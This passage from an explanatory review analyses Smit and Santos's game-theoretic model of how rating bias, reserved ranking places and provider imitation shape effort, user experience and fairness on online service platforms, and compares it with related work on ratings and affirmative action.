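### How providers change what they do

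The providers in the model don't calculate *R*. They copy one another. There are 20 dominant and 20 marginalised providers, and at each step one of them reconsiders. With probability 1/40, that provider just switches from high to low effort or the other way round. Otherwise, the provider looks at a randomly chosen member of the same group and copies that person's level of effort with probability

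$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta u}},$$

where Δ*u* is how much more the other person can expect to earn. This is the *Fermi rule*, a formula that Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took from statistical physics. The number β sets how strongly earnings affect the decision. If β is close to 0, copying is nearly a coin toss, and if it is very large, providers always copy whoever earns more. In between, they usually move to the better strategy but sometimes move to the worse one.

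Imitation of this kind requires very little of people, as Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out. A cleaner needs no theory of the ranking algorithm if she can see that someone in her position earns more by doing things differently. (Smit and Santos call their process a Moran process. Traulsen and Hauert use that name for a different procedure, in which successful individuals produce copies that replace random members of the population, and they call the copying described here *pairwise comparison*.)

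The paper's value of β appears to be misprinted. Smit and Santos give it as *Z*/(*b* − *c*) = 20, where *Z* is the number of providers, but 40/0.2 is 200. They wanted β multiplied by a typical difference in earnings to be close to 1. A hard-working provider with an average share of the jobs earns 0.2/40 = 0.005 per user, and 200 × 0.005 is 1, so 200 is probably the intended value. On a platform that ignores ratings, low effort earns 1.2/40 = 0.03 per user. A hard-working provider who looks at a low-effort one would copy them 99% of the time with β = 200, but only 62% of the time with β = 20.

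With copying alone, everyone in a group would eventually behave the same way, leaving nobody different to copy. Random switching prevents this and keeps the platform moving among 21 × 21 = 441 states, since each group can have from 0 to 20 hard-working members. Over a long period, the share of time the platform spends in each state settles at a fixed value, wherever it started. These shares are the *stationary distribution*, which Smit and Santos find by solving a set of linear equations that require the shares to stay the same after one more step.

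### Three platforms, three outcomes

Smit and Santos illustrate the model with three platforms, A, B and C, which all have lists of ten, no places reserved by group and a bias of 0.3. They call a group "mostly cooperative" if all 20 of its members make a high effort more than half of the time.

On platform A, ratings influence neither the algorithm nor the users (*k*<sub>G</sub> = 0 and γ = 0). A good rating brings in no extra work, so *R* is 1, and providers make an effort only when they occasionally switch to it at random.

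Platform B reserves five places for well-rated providers, and its users have a rating sensitivity of 0.6. Suppose all the dominant providers work hard and none of the marginalised ones do, so that 20 providers are well rated. Each has a 5/20 chance of a reserved place, and those who miss out have a 5/35 chance of a random one, for a total chance of 35.7%. A badly rated provider can only get a random place, with a chance of 5/35, or 14.3%. Well-rated providers are therefore 2.5 times as likely to be on the list. Once there, they are 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely to get the job. Multiplying the two gives *R* = 6.25, which is enough for the dominant group but less than the 8.14 that the marginalised group needs.

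The value of a good rating on platform B depends on how many providers have one, because they compete for the same five places. If *n* providers are well rated, and *n* is at least 5, the same calculation gives

$$R=2.5\left(1+\frac{30}{n}\right).$$

With ten well-rated providers, *R* is 10 and effort is worthwhile for both groups. With 14, *R* falls to 7.9 and marginalised providers start to do better by making less effort. Dominant providers still gain from working hard, and as they fill the well-rated places, effort becomes even less worthwhile for the marginalised group. If all 40 providers worked hard, about 34 would be well rated at any time and *R* would be 4.7. Effort would then not be worthwhile for either group, because five reserved places are too few to reward 40 hard-working providers.

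Smit and Santos found that on platform B the dominant group mostly cooperates and the marginalised group does not. They speculate that marginalised providers have difficulty keeping a good rating and gain too little when they have one, which fits this calculation. The simple rule explains the dominant group less well. The figure of 6.25 uses the average make-up of the list, but averaging the user's choice over all possible lists gives about 6.0. At that value Dora would earn almost the same either way, so the rule alone does not explain why her group's effort is so reliable.

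Platform C reserves all ten places for well-rated providers. As long as at least ten providers have good ratings, users never see anyone else, so cutting corners earns nothing. Effort is also worthwhile when good ratings are rare. If only one provider is well rated, that provider is always on the list and *R* is 10.8, and *R* rises as more providers become well rated. Since *R* is always above 8.14, both groups have a reason to work hard whatever state the platform starts in, and Smit and Santos found that both are mostly cooperative.

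This case also supports the larger value of β. A rough calculation with the paper's formulas suggests that on platform C all 20 dominant providers would be working hard about two thirds of the time with β = 200, but only about a third of the time with β = 20. The result for β = 20 would not meet the paper's definition of mostly cooperative.

### Measuring user experience and fairness

UX, the share of providers who give high-effort service, is an average over time. If *h*<sub>M</sub> and *h*<sub>D</sub> are the numbers of hard-working providers in the marginalised and dominant groups, and *w* is the share of time that the platform spends in each state, then

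$$\mathrm{UX}=\sum_{h_M,\,h_D} w(h_M,h_D)\,\frac{h_M+h_D}{40}.$$

Smit and Santos describe UX as the likelihood that a user's provider makes a high effort, but their formula counts every provider equally, no matter how often users hire them. For example, if only the dominant group works hard on platform B, half of all providers make a high effort, so UX is 0.5. But users pick well-rated providers about six times as often, so about 86% of users get high-effort service. The formula and the description agree when all providers behave alike.

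DPR compares the two groups' earnings, also averaged over time:

$$\mathrm{DPR}=\frac{\min(\bar u_M,\bar u_D)}{\max(\bar u_M,\bar u_D)}.$$

The earnings *ū*<sub>M</sub> and *ū*<sub>D</sub> are what providers have left after the cost of effort. The following values for the three platforms come from the simplified version of the model, without random switching.

| Platform | Who works hard | UX | Users who get high effort | DPR |
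|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nobody uses ratings | Nobody | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| B: five places for well-rated providers | Dominant group | 0.5 | 86% | About 1 |
| C: all ten places for well-rated providers | Both groups | 1 | 100% | About 0.7 |

On platform C, only well-rated providers get jobs. Marginalised providers work as hard as the others but have a good rating only 70% of the time, so they earn about 70% as much.

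Platform B's DPR is more surprising because the two groups earn almost the same, even though dominant providers do about six out of every seven jobs. A dominant provider gets six times as many jobs but keeps a sixth as much from each. By this measure, platform B is fairer than platform C, although it has pushed a whole group into doing a few jobs badly. DPR is therefore hard to interpret unless both groups are working hard. Smit and Santos avoid this problem by searching for the highest DPR only among designs that keep both groups mostly cooperative.

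### What the model leaves out

Smit and Santos assume that the two groups are equally able and have the same costs, so only biased reports can cause inequality in their model. The model therefore cannot show what happens when a platform corrects a gap that partly reflects real differences between the groups.

The model also uses only two ratings, good and bad. The stated reasons are that Airbnb and Uber remove providers whose ratings fall below a threshold, and that most ratings are so high that it mainly matters whether a provider is above or below it. A bad rating in the model is any rating that puts a provider below the platform's threshold, which could be a four-star review, so the two levels differ from the thumbs up or down that removed the pay gap on the home-services platform. The model's bias of 0.3 is also several times the 4 to 5% estimated from that platform's star ratings, so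 the model's results for platforms B and C show what a severe bias could do.

In the model, every user leaves a rating and nobody gives poor work a good one, but real users are less diligent. If they rated only 23% of jobs, as students did in *Evolution of Discrimination on Online Platforms*, a provider who began to cut corners would do about four jobs, on average, before anyone rated one. Lenient ratings would weaken the incentive to make an effort even more. If 10% of poor work got a good rating, the dominant group's threshold for *R* would rise from 6 to 13.5. If more than a sixth did, no value of *R* could make effort more profitable than cutting corners at these margins, because a provider cutting corners earns six times as much per job and would get more than a sixth as many jobs as one who made an effort.

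#### How long a bad rating lasts

In calculating earnings, Smit and Santos also implicitly assume that a hard-working marginalised provider has a good rating at any given moment with probability 1 − ε. That probability is right just after a job, but the rating stays until the next job, and a badly rated provider waits longer for one. The share of hard-working marginalised providers with a bad rating at any given moment is therefore higher than ε. If good ratings bring in six times as much work and the bias ε is 0.3, a hard-working marginalised provider would be well rated only about 28% of the time, instead of 70%.

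This changes the incentive to work hard. After a good report, Mina waits for an average of 1/*p*<sub>G</sub> users before her next job, and after a bad one for 1/*p*<sub>B</sub>. Comparing her earnings over these waits with what she would earn by cutting corners gives a stricter condition:

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{R}+\varepsilon\ \le\ \frac{b-c}{b}=\frac{1}{6}.$$

With a bias of 0.15, *R* would have to be at least 51 instead of 6.88, and with a bias of 0.3, no value would be enough. Platform C would be especially harsh, because a marginalised provider who got one false report would disappear from the list and never have a chance to correct it.

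The model is therefore probably too optimistic about marginalised providers on a platform that judges them by their latest review alone. Most platforms average many reviews, so one false report does less harm and the paper's formula may be more accurate. But the model does not include averages, so it cannot show how accurate the formula is for those platforms.

#### Visible groups and newcomers

Smit and Santos assume that users cannot tell which group a provider belongs to when they choose, and acknowledge that this is idealised. On BlaBlaCar, where passengers see each driver's name and photo, minority drivers with few reviews earn less than similar drivers, and the gap shrinks as reviews accumulate. If users avoid a group directly, its members benefit less from a place on the list, and a good rating might not bring them enough work to justify their effort.

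Monachou and Ashlagi model that situation in *Discrimination in Online Markets*. In their model, employers can see a worker's group, and some underestimate minority workers before seeing any reviews. Like the passengers in Lambin and Palikot's model, each employer combines this first impression with the worker's reviews. Suppose the first impression counts as much as ten reviews, and an unbiased employer initially gives a minority worker a 50% chance of being skilled while a biased one gives 30%. The difference between their estimates is 20 percentage points at the start, 10 after ten reviews and 2 after ninety. Minority workers still do worse over their whole time on the platform because they lose work at the beginning.

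In Smit and Santos's model the bias does not fade in this way, because every new report can be wrong. Monachou and Ashlagi's workers have a fixed level of skill and cannot respond to unfair treatment by putting in less effort. They also arrive without reviews and eventually leave, whereas Smit and Santos's 40 providers all have a rating already and stay for good, even when they earn almost nothing. On a real platform, some marginalised providers who could not make a living would leave, and newcomers would have to find their first customers without a rating.

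## The trade-off when every group must be ranked by the same rule

A platform that has to ignore group membership must set *k*<sub>M</sub> to 0, but it can still choose *k*<sub>G</sub>, the number of places it reserves for well-rated providers. Smit and Santos varied *k*<sub>G</sub> for users who compare 20 providers (*k* = 20), strongly avoid badly rated ones (γ = 0.8) and report 15% of marginalised providers' good work as bad (ε = 0.15).

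UX rose with *k*<sub>G</sub> throughout. Neither group was mostly cooperative at low values of *k*<sub>G</sub>, only the dominant group was at somewhat higher values, and both were above that. In the range where both groups were mostly cooperative, DPR peaked at an intermediate value of *k*<sub>G</sub>, then fell as *k*<sub>G</sub> rose towards 20.

The Pareto front is therefore the interval from the *k*<sub>G</sub> with the highest DPR up to *k*. Within this interval, a higher value gives better UX but worse DPR. A value just below the interval is worse on both measures than the value at its lower end.

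This holds only among designs that keep both groups mostly cooperative. Under the strict definition of Pareto optimality, a platform full of careless cleaners would also be optimal, because its DPR is 1.

### Who gains when the platform reserves fewer places

This illustration, which is not a result from the paper, uses average numbers to show where the trade-off comes from. Suppose all 40 providers make an effort. All 20 dominant providers are then well rated, along with about 17 of the 20 marginalised ones. The other three also did good work but got a false report.

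With *k*<sub>G</sub> = 20, the platform draws the whole list from the 37 well-rated providers. Each of them gets 1/37 of the jobs, and the other three providers get none. The marginalised group has 17 well-rated providers and the dominant group has 20, so the marginalised group gets 0.85 times as many jobs as the dominant group.

With *k*<sub>G</sub> = 10, the platform draws ten of the 37 well-rated providers, then ten more at random from the remaining 30, who include the three with false reports. A well-rated provider now has a 51% chance of being on the list and a badly rated one a 33% chance. Users are five times as likely to pick a well-rated provider from the list as a badly rated one, which has a weight of 0.2. Together, these differences make a well-rated provider 7.7 times as likely to get the job. The three providers with false reports each get about an eighth as much work as the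 others instead of none, and the ratio of the marginalised group's demand to the dominant group's rises from 0.85 to 0.87.

So far this has not harmed users, because those three providers do good work, but providers who do bad work would harm them. The platform cannot tell a cleaner with a false report from one who left the bathroom dirty, so a place open to the first is also open to the second. A provider who cuts corners gets no jobs with *k*<sub>G</sub> = 20, but with *k*<sub>G</sub> = 10 that provider gets a few and keeps 1.2 from each instead of 0.2. A marginalised provider who works hard then earns only 12% more than one who doesn't, and a dominant provider 28% more.

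Providers who learn by copying one another can easily miss a difference of 12%. With β = 200, the value that Smit and Santos probably intended, a hard-working marginalised provider who looks at a careless one would copy them 29% of the time when *k*<sub>G</sub> is 20 and 48% of the time, or nearly at random, when it is 10. Careless work therefore spreads more easily and lasts longer. Under equal treatment, fairness makes the user experience worse in this way because the platform can soften the penalty for a false report only by also softening the penalty for bad work.

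Smit and Santos explain the rise in UX differently. They point out that users who see more well-rated providers are more likely to choose one who makes an effort. But since their UX formula ignores whom users choose, the measured rise has to come from changes in effort.

### Why the platform cannot go much further

If reserving ten places is fairer than reserving 20, it might seem that reserving none would be fairer still. But below a certain point, effort stops paying. Let *R* again be how many times likelier a user is to pick a particular well-rated provider than a particular badly rated one. If *n* providers are well rated, the average numbers give

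$$R=5\left(1+\frac{20\,k_G}{n\,(20-k_G)}\right).$$

The 5 comes from the users' own choices and the bracketed term from the platform's list. Effort is worthwhile for dominant providers when *R* is at least 6, and for marginalised providers at this level of bias when it is at least 6.88. With 37 well-rated providers, lowering *k*<sub>G</sub> from 9 to 8 reduces *R* from 7.2 to 6.8, so effort stops being worthwhile for marginalised providers while it still is for dominant ones.

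Their effort falls gradually, because a good rating brings in more work when fewer providers have one. The decline stops when the remaining marginalised providers would earn the same whether or not they work hard. The table shows that balance for several values of *k*<sub>G</sub>, without random switching or copying mistakes. All 20 dominant providers work hard in every row.

| *k*<sub>G</sub> | Marginalised providers who work hard | UX | Marginalised group's jobs relative to the dominant group's | DPR |
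|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

As *k*<sub>G</sub> falls from 9 to 5, the marginalised group goes from working as hard as the dominant group to making no effort, and it loses most of its jobs. As on platform B, DPR barely changes, and it even rises slightly in the last row. Below *k*<sub>G</sub> = 4, the dominant group's effort starts to drop as well.

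The table also shows how a rule that looks neutral can lower parity. Suppose a platform decides to show only well-rated providers and raises *k*<sub>G</sub> from 10 to 20. The new rule doesn't mention groups, but it takes work only from providers with bad ratings, and when everyone works hard, all of those providers belong to the marginalised group.

### How much parity is there to gain?

Very little, in this illustration. When everyone works hard, the marginalised group's relative demand is 1 − ε + ε/*R*: its members have a good rating with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise get 1/*R* of the usual work. Since *R* must be at least (6 − ε)/(1 − ε) to keep them working, parity cannot rise above

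$$\frac{6\,(1-\varepsilon)}{6-\varepsilon}.$$

For a bias of 0.15, this ceiling is 0.872, compared with 0.85 when the platform reserves every place. For a bias of 0.3, it is 0.74 instead of 0.70. Whatever the bias, equal treatment can add at most about five percentage points at these margins, and most of the gap remains.

The tight margins are part of the reason. If a job brought in 2 instead of 1.2, providers would need less encouragement, and the ceiling on parity at a bias of 0.15 would be 0.92. But the platform still could not reach that ceiling by changing its list. Even if it ignored ratings completely, users with a sensitivity of 0.8 would avoid badly rated providers, and parity would be 0.88.

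The range of choice is even narrower when providers make mistakes in copying. A rough calculation with the paper's formulas and β = 200 suggests that both groups mostly cooperate only when *k*<sub>G</sub> is at least about 14 or 15. As *k*<sub>G</sub> increases from there to 20, UX rises from roughly 0.95 to 0.97 and DPR falls from roughly 0.86 to 0.85. Both changes are in the same direction as in the paper. Smit and Santos call the trade-off "fundamental", and it does follow from the structure of the problem, but both changes are small here. The larger drawback of equal treatment is the gap of about 14% that remains at the fairest point on the front.

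#### What shrinks the front

Smit and Santos repeated the search for other values of ε and γ, again with a list of 20. They found that the *k*<sub>G</sub> with the highest DPR rises with the rating bias. The upper end of the front stays at 20, so the front shrinks. Under the simple rule with γ at 0.8, the lowest *k*<sub>G</sub> at which effort is worthwhile for everyone also rises, from 7 for a bias of 0.05 to 9 for 0.15, 11 for 0.3 and 13 for 0.5. A group that loses more of its good reports needs a larger reward for the ones it gets, so the platforms with the most bias have the least room to reduce their reliance on ratings.

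Smit and Santos report that this *k*<sub>G</sub> also rises with rating sensitivity, γ. This is harder to explain, because more sensitive users punish bad ratings themselves, so the platform should have to do less. By the simple rule, with a bias of 0.15, the lowest workable *k*<sub>G</sub> falls from 16 when γ is 0.6 to 9 when it is 0.8, and at 0.9 users alone provide enough incentive. Smit and Santos interpret the rise to mean that "biased and unreliable reputations" require more from the platform. But they also treat γ as a measure of users' trust in the ratings, so their explanation fits a low γ better than a high one. The simple rule leaves out random switching and copying mistakes, so it cannot settle the matter, but the claim about γ deserves caution and could be checked with their public code.

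#### If a bad rating lasts

The small gain also depends on the assumption that a hard-working marginalised provider is well rated 85% of the time under any design. If a rating instead lasts until the provider's next job, the choice of *k*<sub>G</sub> matters far more. With *k*<sub>G</sub> = 20, false reports would eventually shut out the whole marginalised group permanently, because the 20 dominant providers can fill the list. With *k*<sub>G</sub> = 10, random places would let marginalised providers back onto it, and if they all kept working hard, they would get nearly half as many jobs as dominant providers.

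They would have little reason to keep working hard, though, because *R* would be about 9 instead of the 51 needed. So both the gain in fairness and the damage to incentives are larger.

### Other ways to rely less on ratings

Reserving fewer places is only one way to give ratings less influence. A platform can also change how it calculates them. Ma, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Producer Fairness and Efficiency via Prior-Weighted Rating System Design*, studied scores that start from a common value and move away from it as ratings arrive. If the starting value is *m*, it counts as much as *s* ratings, and the provider has *g* good ratings out of *t*, the score is

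$$\frac{s\,m+g}{s+t}.$$

With *s* = 0, the score is the plain average. With a very large *s*, everyone has nearly the same score and ratings hardly matter.

Ma and colleagues simulated a market in which users choose among five products at a time, mostly picking those that look best so far. They based product quality on data about how much of each video people watched on a sharing platform. Switching from the plain average to one with a lightly weighted starting value reduced unfairness by 30% and the quality of matches by 10%. When the starting value was weighted so heavily that ratings hardly counted, users' total loss from not getting the best available product almost tripled. The published version of the paper, from 2025, reports the same trade-off in simulations based on 19 datasets, and Ma and colleagues conclude that platforms should deliberately choose how to balance fairness against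 match quality.

Their trade-off looks more favorable than Smit and Santos's, but they measure a different kind of unfairness. In their model, ratings are noisy but unbiased, and unfairness means that equally good products get different amounts of attention. Much of this difference comes from luck. Among the best products, those that got four good ratings from their first four buyers went on to sell more than six times as often as those that got only one. A starting value reduces the effect of luck because a few early ratings then count for less.

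A starting value does less to correct a bias that recurs in new ratings. Suppose users report all of Dora's jobs as good, but only 85% of Mina's. If the starting value is 0.79 and counts as ten ratings, their scores after 20 jobs are 0.93 and 0.83, a gap of 0.10 instead of the 0.15 it would be without the starting value. After 200 jobs, the gap is back to 0.14. If the platform sorts by score, Dora ranks first in both cases.

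The two studies also differ in why users lose out. In Ma and colleagues' model, quality is fixed and the platform takes longer to find the best products. Smit and Santos let quality change, and users lose out because fewer providers make an effort. Users of a real platform that relies less on its ratings could be harmed in both ways. Ma and colleagues left out strategic behaviour by producers, although they expect the trade-off to remain when it is included.

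#### A parallel in college admissions

Economists studied the same problem earlier in American college admissions, where some states had barred public universities from considering race. Chan and Eyster (2000), in *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality?*, modelled an admissions office that wants both good students and a diverse class. When the office may consider group identity, it takes the best applicants from each group. A ban generally leads it to admit partly at random, so it no longer gets the best applicants from either group. Lowering *k*<sub>G</sub> has much the same effect on a platform, because it allocates places partly at random.

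Chan and Eyster took applicants' qualifications as given. Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006), in *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, let applicants decide how hard to work, and found the same conflict with effort as in Smit and Santos's model. In their version, effort is more costly on average for the disadvantaged group, so fewer of its members work hard. Colleges want to admit more of that group but must apply one rule to everyone. If π₁ and π₂ are the shares of hard workers in the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and *B* is how much effort raises anyone's chance of admission, then the gap between the groups' admission rates is

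$$(\pi_1-\pi_2)\,B.$$

For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of the other work hard, and hard work raises the chance of admission by *B* = 30 percentage points, the gap in admission rates is 6 points. Colleges can shrink the gap by making effort count for less, but fewer applicants then work hard. As the target approaches equal admission rates, *B* and the share of applicants who work hard both approach zero.

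Fryer and colleagues study groups that differ in their costs, while Smit and Santos study groups that differ only in how users rate them. Because their results agree despite this difference, the problem evidently doesn't depend on what causes the gap. A rule that ignores group membership can help the group that does worse on some measure only by making that measure matter less, and here the measure also gives people a reason to work.

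Both models are theoretical. Fryer and colleagues' empirical estimates cover only the short run, before applicants adjust their effort. Using data on students at seven selective colleges, they estimated that ignoring race while keeping the same number of Black students would lower the predicted performance of the class by anywhere from less than one to more than 6.6 percentage points, compared with considering race openly. These figures are rough because the data covered only enrolled students, not all applicants.

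#### Rules that use other information

Fryer and colleagues describe how a college that ignores race could, instead of using a lottery, give less weight to test scores and more to extracurricular activities, if the groups differ less on those. A platform could likewise give more weight to how quickly cleaners answer messages. Smit and Santos's front does not include such designs, because their platform has data only on ratings and groups. Equal treatment might therefore do better in practice than *k*<sub>G</sub> alone allows. But the incentive problem would remain, because cleaners would have more reason to answer messages promptly and less reason to clean thoroughly.

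*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that the best combinations of usefulness and fairness come from a separate cut-off score for each group, as long as the decision-maker can set each group's rule independently. A single rule for everyone will therefore usually do worse, unless other data reveal, at least approximately, who belongs to which group. The rule can then in effect apply different cut-offs without using group membership as an input. The proof doesn't carry over directly to a list with a fixed number of places, where a place given to one group is taken from another, but it suggests that the requirement to use one rule causes much of the loss in usefulness or fairness under equal treatment.

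## What changes when the platform may favour the group that is rated unfairly

A platform that is allowed to use group membership can set *k*<sub>M</sub> above 0 to reserve places for well-rated marginalised providers. To test this, Smit and Santos started each platform from a compromise under equal treatment, the *k*<sub>G</sub> that gave the highest product of UX and DPR. They then held *k*<sub>G</sub> fixed and varied only *k*<sub>M</sub>, reasoning that a platform might want users to go on seeing the same mix of ratings.

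Changing the number of reserved places, *k*<sub>M</sub>, affected DPR a lot but hardly affected UX. With a list of 20 and a rating sensitivity of 0.8, DPR was highest with three reserved places when the rating bias was 0.15, and with nine when it was 0.5. UX peaked at the same values, so the fairest of these designs was also the best for users.

### Why users lose nothing

Under equal treatment, the platform could help Mina after a false report only by opening places to badly rated providers, including careless ones. Reserved places avoid this because, as Smit and Santos explain, raising *k*<sub>M</sub> changes which group the well-rated providers on the list come from, but not how many of them users see.

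The earlier illustration with a bias of 0.15 shows how far this can go. All 40 providers work hard, so 20 dominant and about 17 marginalised providers are well rated. The platform fills the whole list with well-rated providers (*k*<sub>G</sub> = *k* = 20), and without reserved places an average list has 9.2 marginalised providers and 10.8 dominant ones. Now let *k*<sub>M</sub> be 3. The platform first picks three of the 17 well-rated marginalised providers, then draws the other 17 places from the 34 well-rated providers who remain, 14 of them marginalised. The average number of marginalised providers on the list is

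$$3+17\times\frac{14}{34}=10.$$

A group that fills half the list gets half the jobs, so DPR is 1. Careless providers still get no work, so UX is also 1 if nobody switches at random or copies by mistake. No design can do better on either measure, so the Pareto front, which was a range of compromises under equal treatment, shrinks to a single point.

The number of marginalised providers with a false report is also three. When the list has 20 places and each group has 20 providers, the right number of reserved places is always 20ε. For a bias of 0.5, that is ten places, one more than in the paper, probably because the paper's *k*<sub>G</sub> was a little below 20. The same kind of calculation with *k*<sub>G</sub> = 18 gives nine.

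Over many users, Mina and Dora now appear on the list equally often, which is what one would want for two people who do the same work. Dora might still object because, when both have good ratings, Mina has a 59% chance of being on the list (10/17) and Dora has only a 50% chance (10/20). But Mina has a good rating only 85% of the time, and 85% of 59% is 50%.

The reserved places also even out the incentive to work. A marginalised provider who works hard now expects as many jobs as a hard-working dominant one, and a careless provider from either group expects none. With β = 200, the chance that a hard-working provider copies a careless one falls from 29% to 27% for marginalised providers and rises from 25% to 27% for dominant ones. These changes nearly cancel out, so total effort, and therefore UX, stays almost the same.

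### Where the trade-off returns

Whether the two peaks match depends on the users. Smit and Santos report that UX and DPR peak at the same *k*<sub>M</sub> when γ is high enough (0.8 in their comparison). When γ is low, the peaks separate, and the platform again has to choose between UX and DPR. The averages used above do not explain this, because they imply that equal demand and equal incentives occur together at any γ. A likely reason is that careless providers last longer when users pay little attention to ratings. Each of them keeps six times as much per job as a hard-working provider, so DPR then partly reflects which group has more careless members.

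UX also suffers if the platform reserves nearly all of its *k*<sub>G</sub> places. Suppose *k*<sub>G</sub> is 15, γ is 0.8 and all 15 places go to the marginalised group. Dominant providers can then appear only in the five random places, where a good rating doesn't help them. The one remaining advantage of a good rating is that users prefer it, so *R* for a dominant provider falls to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=5,$$

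which is below the 6 that makes effort worthwhile. Even with 14 reserved places *R* is only 5.9. With 13 it is 6.7, so effort still pays, but by then dominant providers earn less than 40% as much as marginalised ones. The platform would have become very unfair to Dora well before her group stopped cleaning properly.

In the paper, this fall in UX appears only when the bias is low and *k*<sub>M</sub> is very high. If the bias is 0.5, only about ten marginalised providers are well rated, so they can fill at most ten reserved places, and under the list rule the rest of the *k*<sub>G</sub> places go to well-rated dominant providers.

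The same shortage limits how much bias the platform can correct. With a bias of 0.6, about eight marginalised providers are well rated. Even if all eight are on every list of 20, dominant providers fill the other 12 places, so DPR cannot exceed 0.67. That is still much better than the 0.40 without reserved places.

Short lists have a different problem, because reserving even one place may be too much. If users compare only three providers and the bias is 0.15, reserving no place gives a DPR of 0.85, while reserving one of the three gives 0.59, but with the dominant group worse off. To balance the groups, the platform would have to reserve a place in the lists of only about one in four users. It could do that by varying the list at random, as Singh and Joachims do with their rankings.

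Parity is harder to reach when users can see a provider's group. If they are 10% less likely to pick a marginalised provider than a dominant one with the same rating, the 17 well-rated marginalised providers attract as much demand as 15.3 would without this bias, and the number of places needed for parity rises from 3 to 4.7.

Reserved places do not fix bad ratings that last until the provider's next job. With *k*<sub>G</sub> at 20, false reports would still shut out the whole marginalised group, because reserved places go only to providers who still have a good rating. Extra jobs speed this up, because each job is another chance of a false report. Such a platform would also need to assign some places at random, or give badly rated providers another way to earn a new rating.

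### Reserving too many places

DPR has a sharp peak, and Smit and Santos acknowledge that a platform can overshoot it. In the illustration with *k*<sub>G</sub> = 20, the marginalised group's jobs relative to the dominant group's are

$$\frac{20\,(1-\varepsilon)}{20-k_M},$$

as long as there are enough well-rated marginalised providers to fill the reserved places. DPR is this number, or its inverse if it is above 1. For a bias of 0.15, it works out as follows.

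| Reserved places (*k*<sub>M</sub>) | Marginalised providers on the list | DPR | Group that earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 0.85 | Dominant |
| 1 | 9.4 | 0.89 | Dominant |
| 3 | 10.0 | 1.00 | Neither |
| 5 | 10.6 | 0.88 | Marginalised |
| 6 | 11.0 | 0.82 | Marginalised |
| 10 | 12.6 | 0.59 | Marginalised |

Ten reserved places would be right for a bias of 0.5. If the bias is really 0.15, they produce a DPR of 0.59, much worse than the 0.85 from doing nothing. The platform can overestimate the bias somewhat and still do better by reserving places than by doing nothing, as long as its estimate is less than about twice the true value (2ε − ε², to be exact).

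When the bias is small, reserving even a few places can overcorrect for it. The home-services platform's star ratings suggested a bias of 4 to 5%. At 5%, one reserved place gives parity, two are about as bad as none, and three reduce DPR to 0.89. If there is no bias, three reserved places give the marginalised group the same advantage that a bias of 0.15 would have given the dominant group.

Users are unlikely to alert the platform to this kind of mistake. UX is flat, so a platform that watches only customer satisfaction could reserve six places instead of three and notice nothing. It would have to compare what the two groups earn. (It could also adjust *k*<sub>M</sub> until those earnings match, which requires no estimate of ε but assumes that the groups do equally good work.)

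*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in a different kind of ranking. It tested a correction that samples more people from the unprivileged group while collecting the data for a ranking. With the right sampling ratio, the gaps between the groups in exposure and in ranking errors were close to zero. But because the result depended on choosing that ratio correctly, the paper concludes that the method is unreliable. When the unprivileged group made up less than 45% or more than 55% of the population, only extreme ratios worked. Smit and Santos's groups are always the same size, so their best values of *k*<sub>M</sub> cannot be assumed to suit a platform where the marginalised group is a small minority.

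### Choosing without knowing the bias

A real platform knows at best a range for ε. Smit and Santos therefore gave the platform an interval in which every value is equally likely, and let it choose both *k*<sub>G</sub> and *k*<sub>M</sub>, provided that both groups stayed mostly cooperative. They compared the *maximin* rule, which picks the design with the highest worst-case DPR over the interval, with a rule that picks the design with the highest average DPR.

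The true bias was 0.35. The two rules gave almost identical results until the interval was 0.525 wide, from 0.0875 to 0.6125, and diverged after that. Both still did better than a platform that kept *k*<sub>M</sub> at 0, even with an interval 0.7 wide. (It is unclear which platform these results describe. The text gives a list length of 7 and a γ of 0.8, while the figure's caption gives 20 and 0.65.)

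The illustration with *k*<sub>G</sub> = 20 helps show why the rules agree. Suppose the platform knows only that the bias is between 0.2 and 0.5. With seven reserved places, DPR is 0.81 at the lower end and 0.77 at the upper end, and averages 0.89 over the interval. No other number of reserved places has a better worst case or average, so seven is the best choice under both rules. Without reserved places, the worst case is 0.50 and the average is 0.65.

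Smit and Santos's conclusion that allowing *k*<sub>M</sub> to vary is "risk-free" is too strong. Part of the result is guaranteed in advance, because the maximin rule can choose *k*<sub>M</sub> = 0, so its worst case can never be worse than with no reserved places. The rule also did better on average, which is more informative.

More importantly, every interval in the experiment was centred on the true bias, so the experiment did not test systematic error. If the platform believes that the bias is between 0.2 and 0.5 when it is really 0.05, its seven places produce a DPR of 0.68, whereas doing nothing would have produced 0.95. This could easily happen, since a platform that mistakes a real difference in service for bias will overestimate ε every time, however many ratings it collects.

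A cautious platform could reserve only as many places as the lowest plausible bias justifies, which is four if the bias is thought to lie between 0.2 and 0.5. The worst case is then 0.63 instead of 0.77, but the platform cannot reserve too many places unless the true bias is below 0.2.

### Does favouring a group weaken its effort?

So far the favoured group has had good reason to keep working hard. Economists have long worried that favouring a group could instead weaken its incentive to do so, and the best-known argument comes from *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993). In its model, workers decide whether to acquire a skill, and employers then decide whom to put in a better job. Employers see a worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not the skill itself. If they expect few skilled workers in one group, they require a higher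 test result from its members. Fewer of them then find training worthwhile, which confirms the employers' expectation even though the groups started out identical.

Now the government requires employers to promote both groups at the same rate. Employers who still doubt the disadvantaged group can comply by lowering the promotion standard for its members, possibly so far that they no longer need to train.

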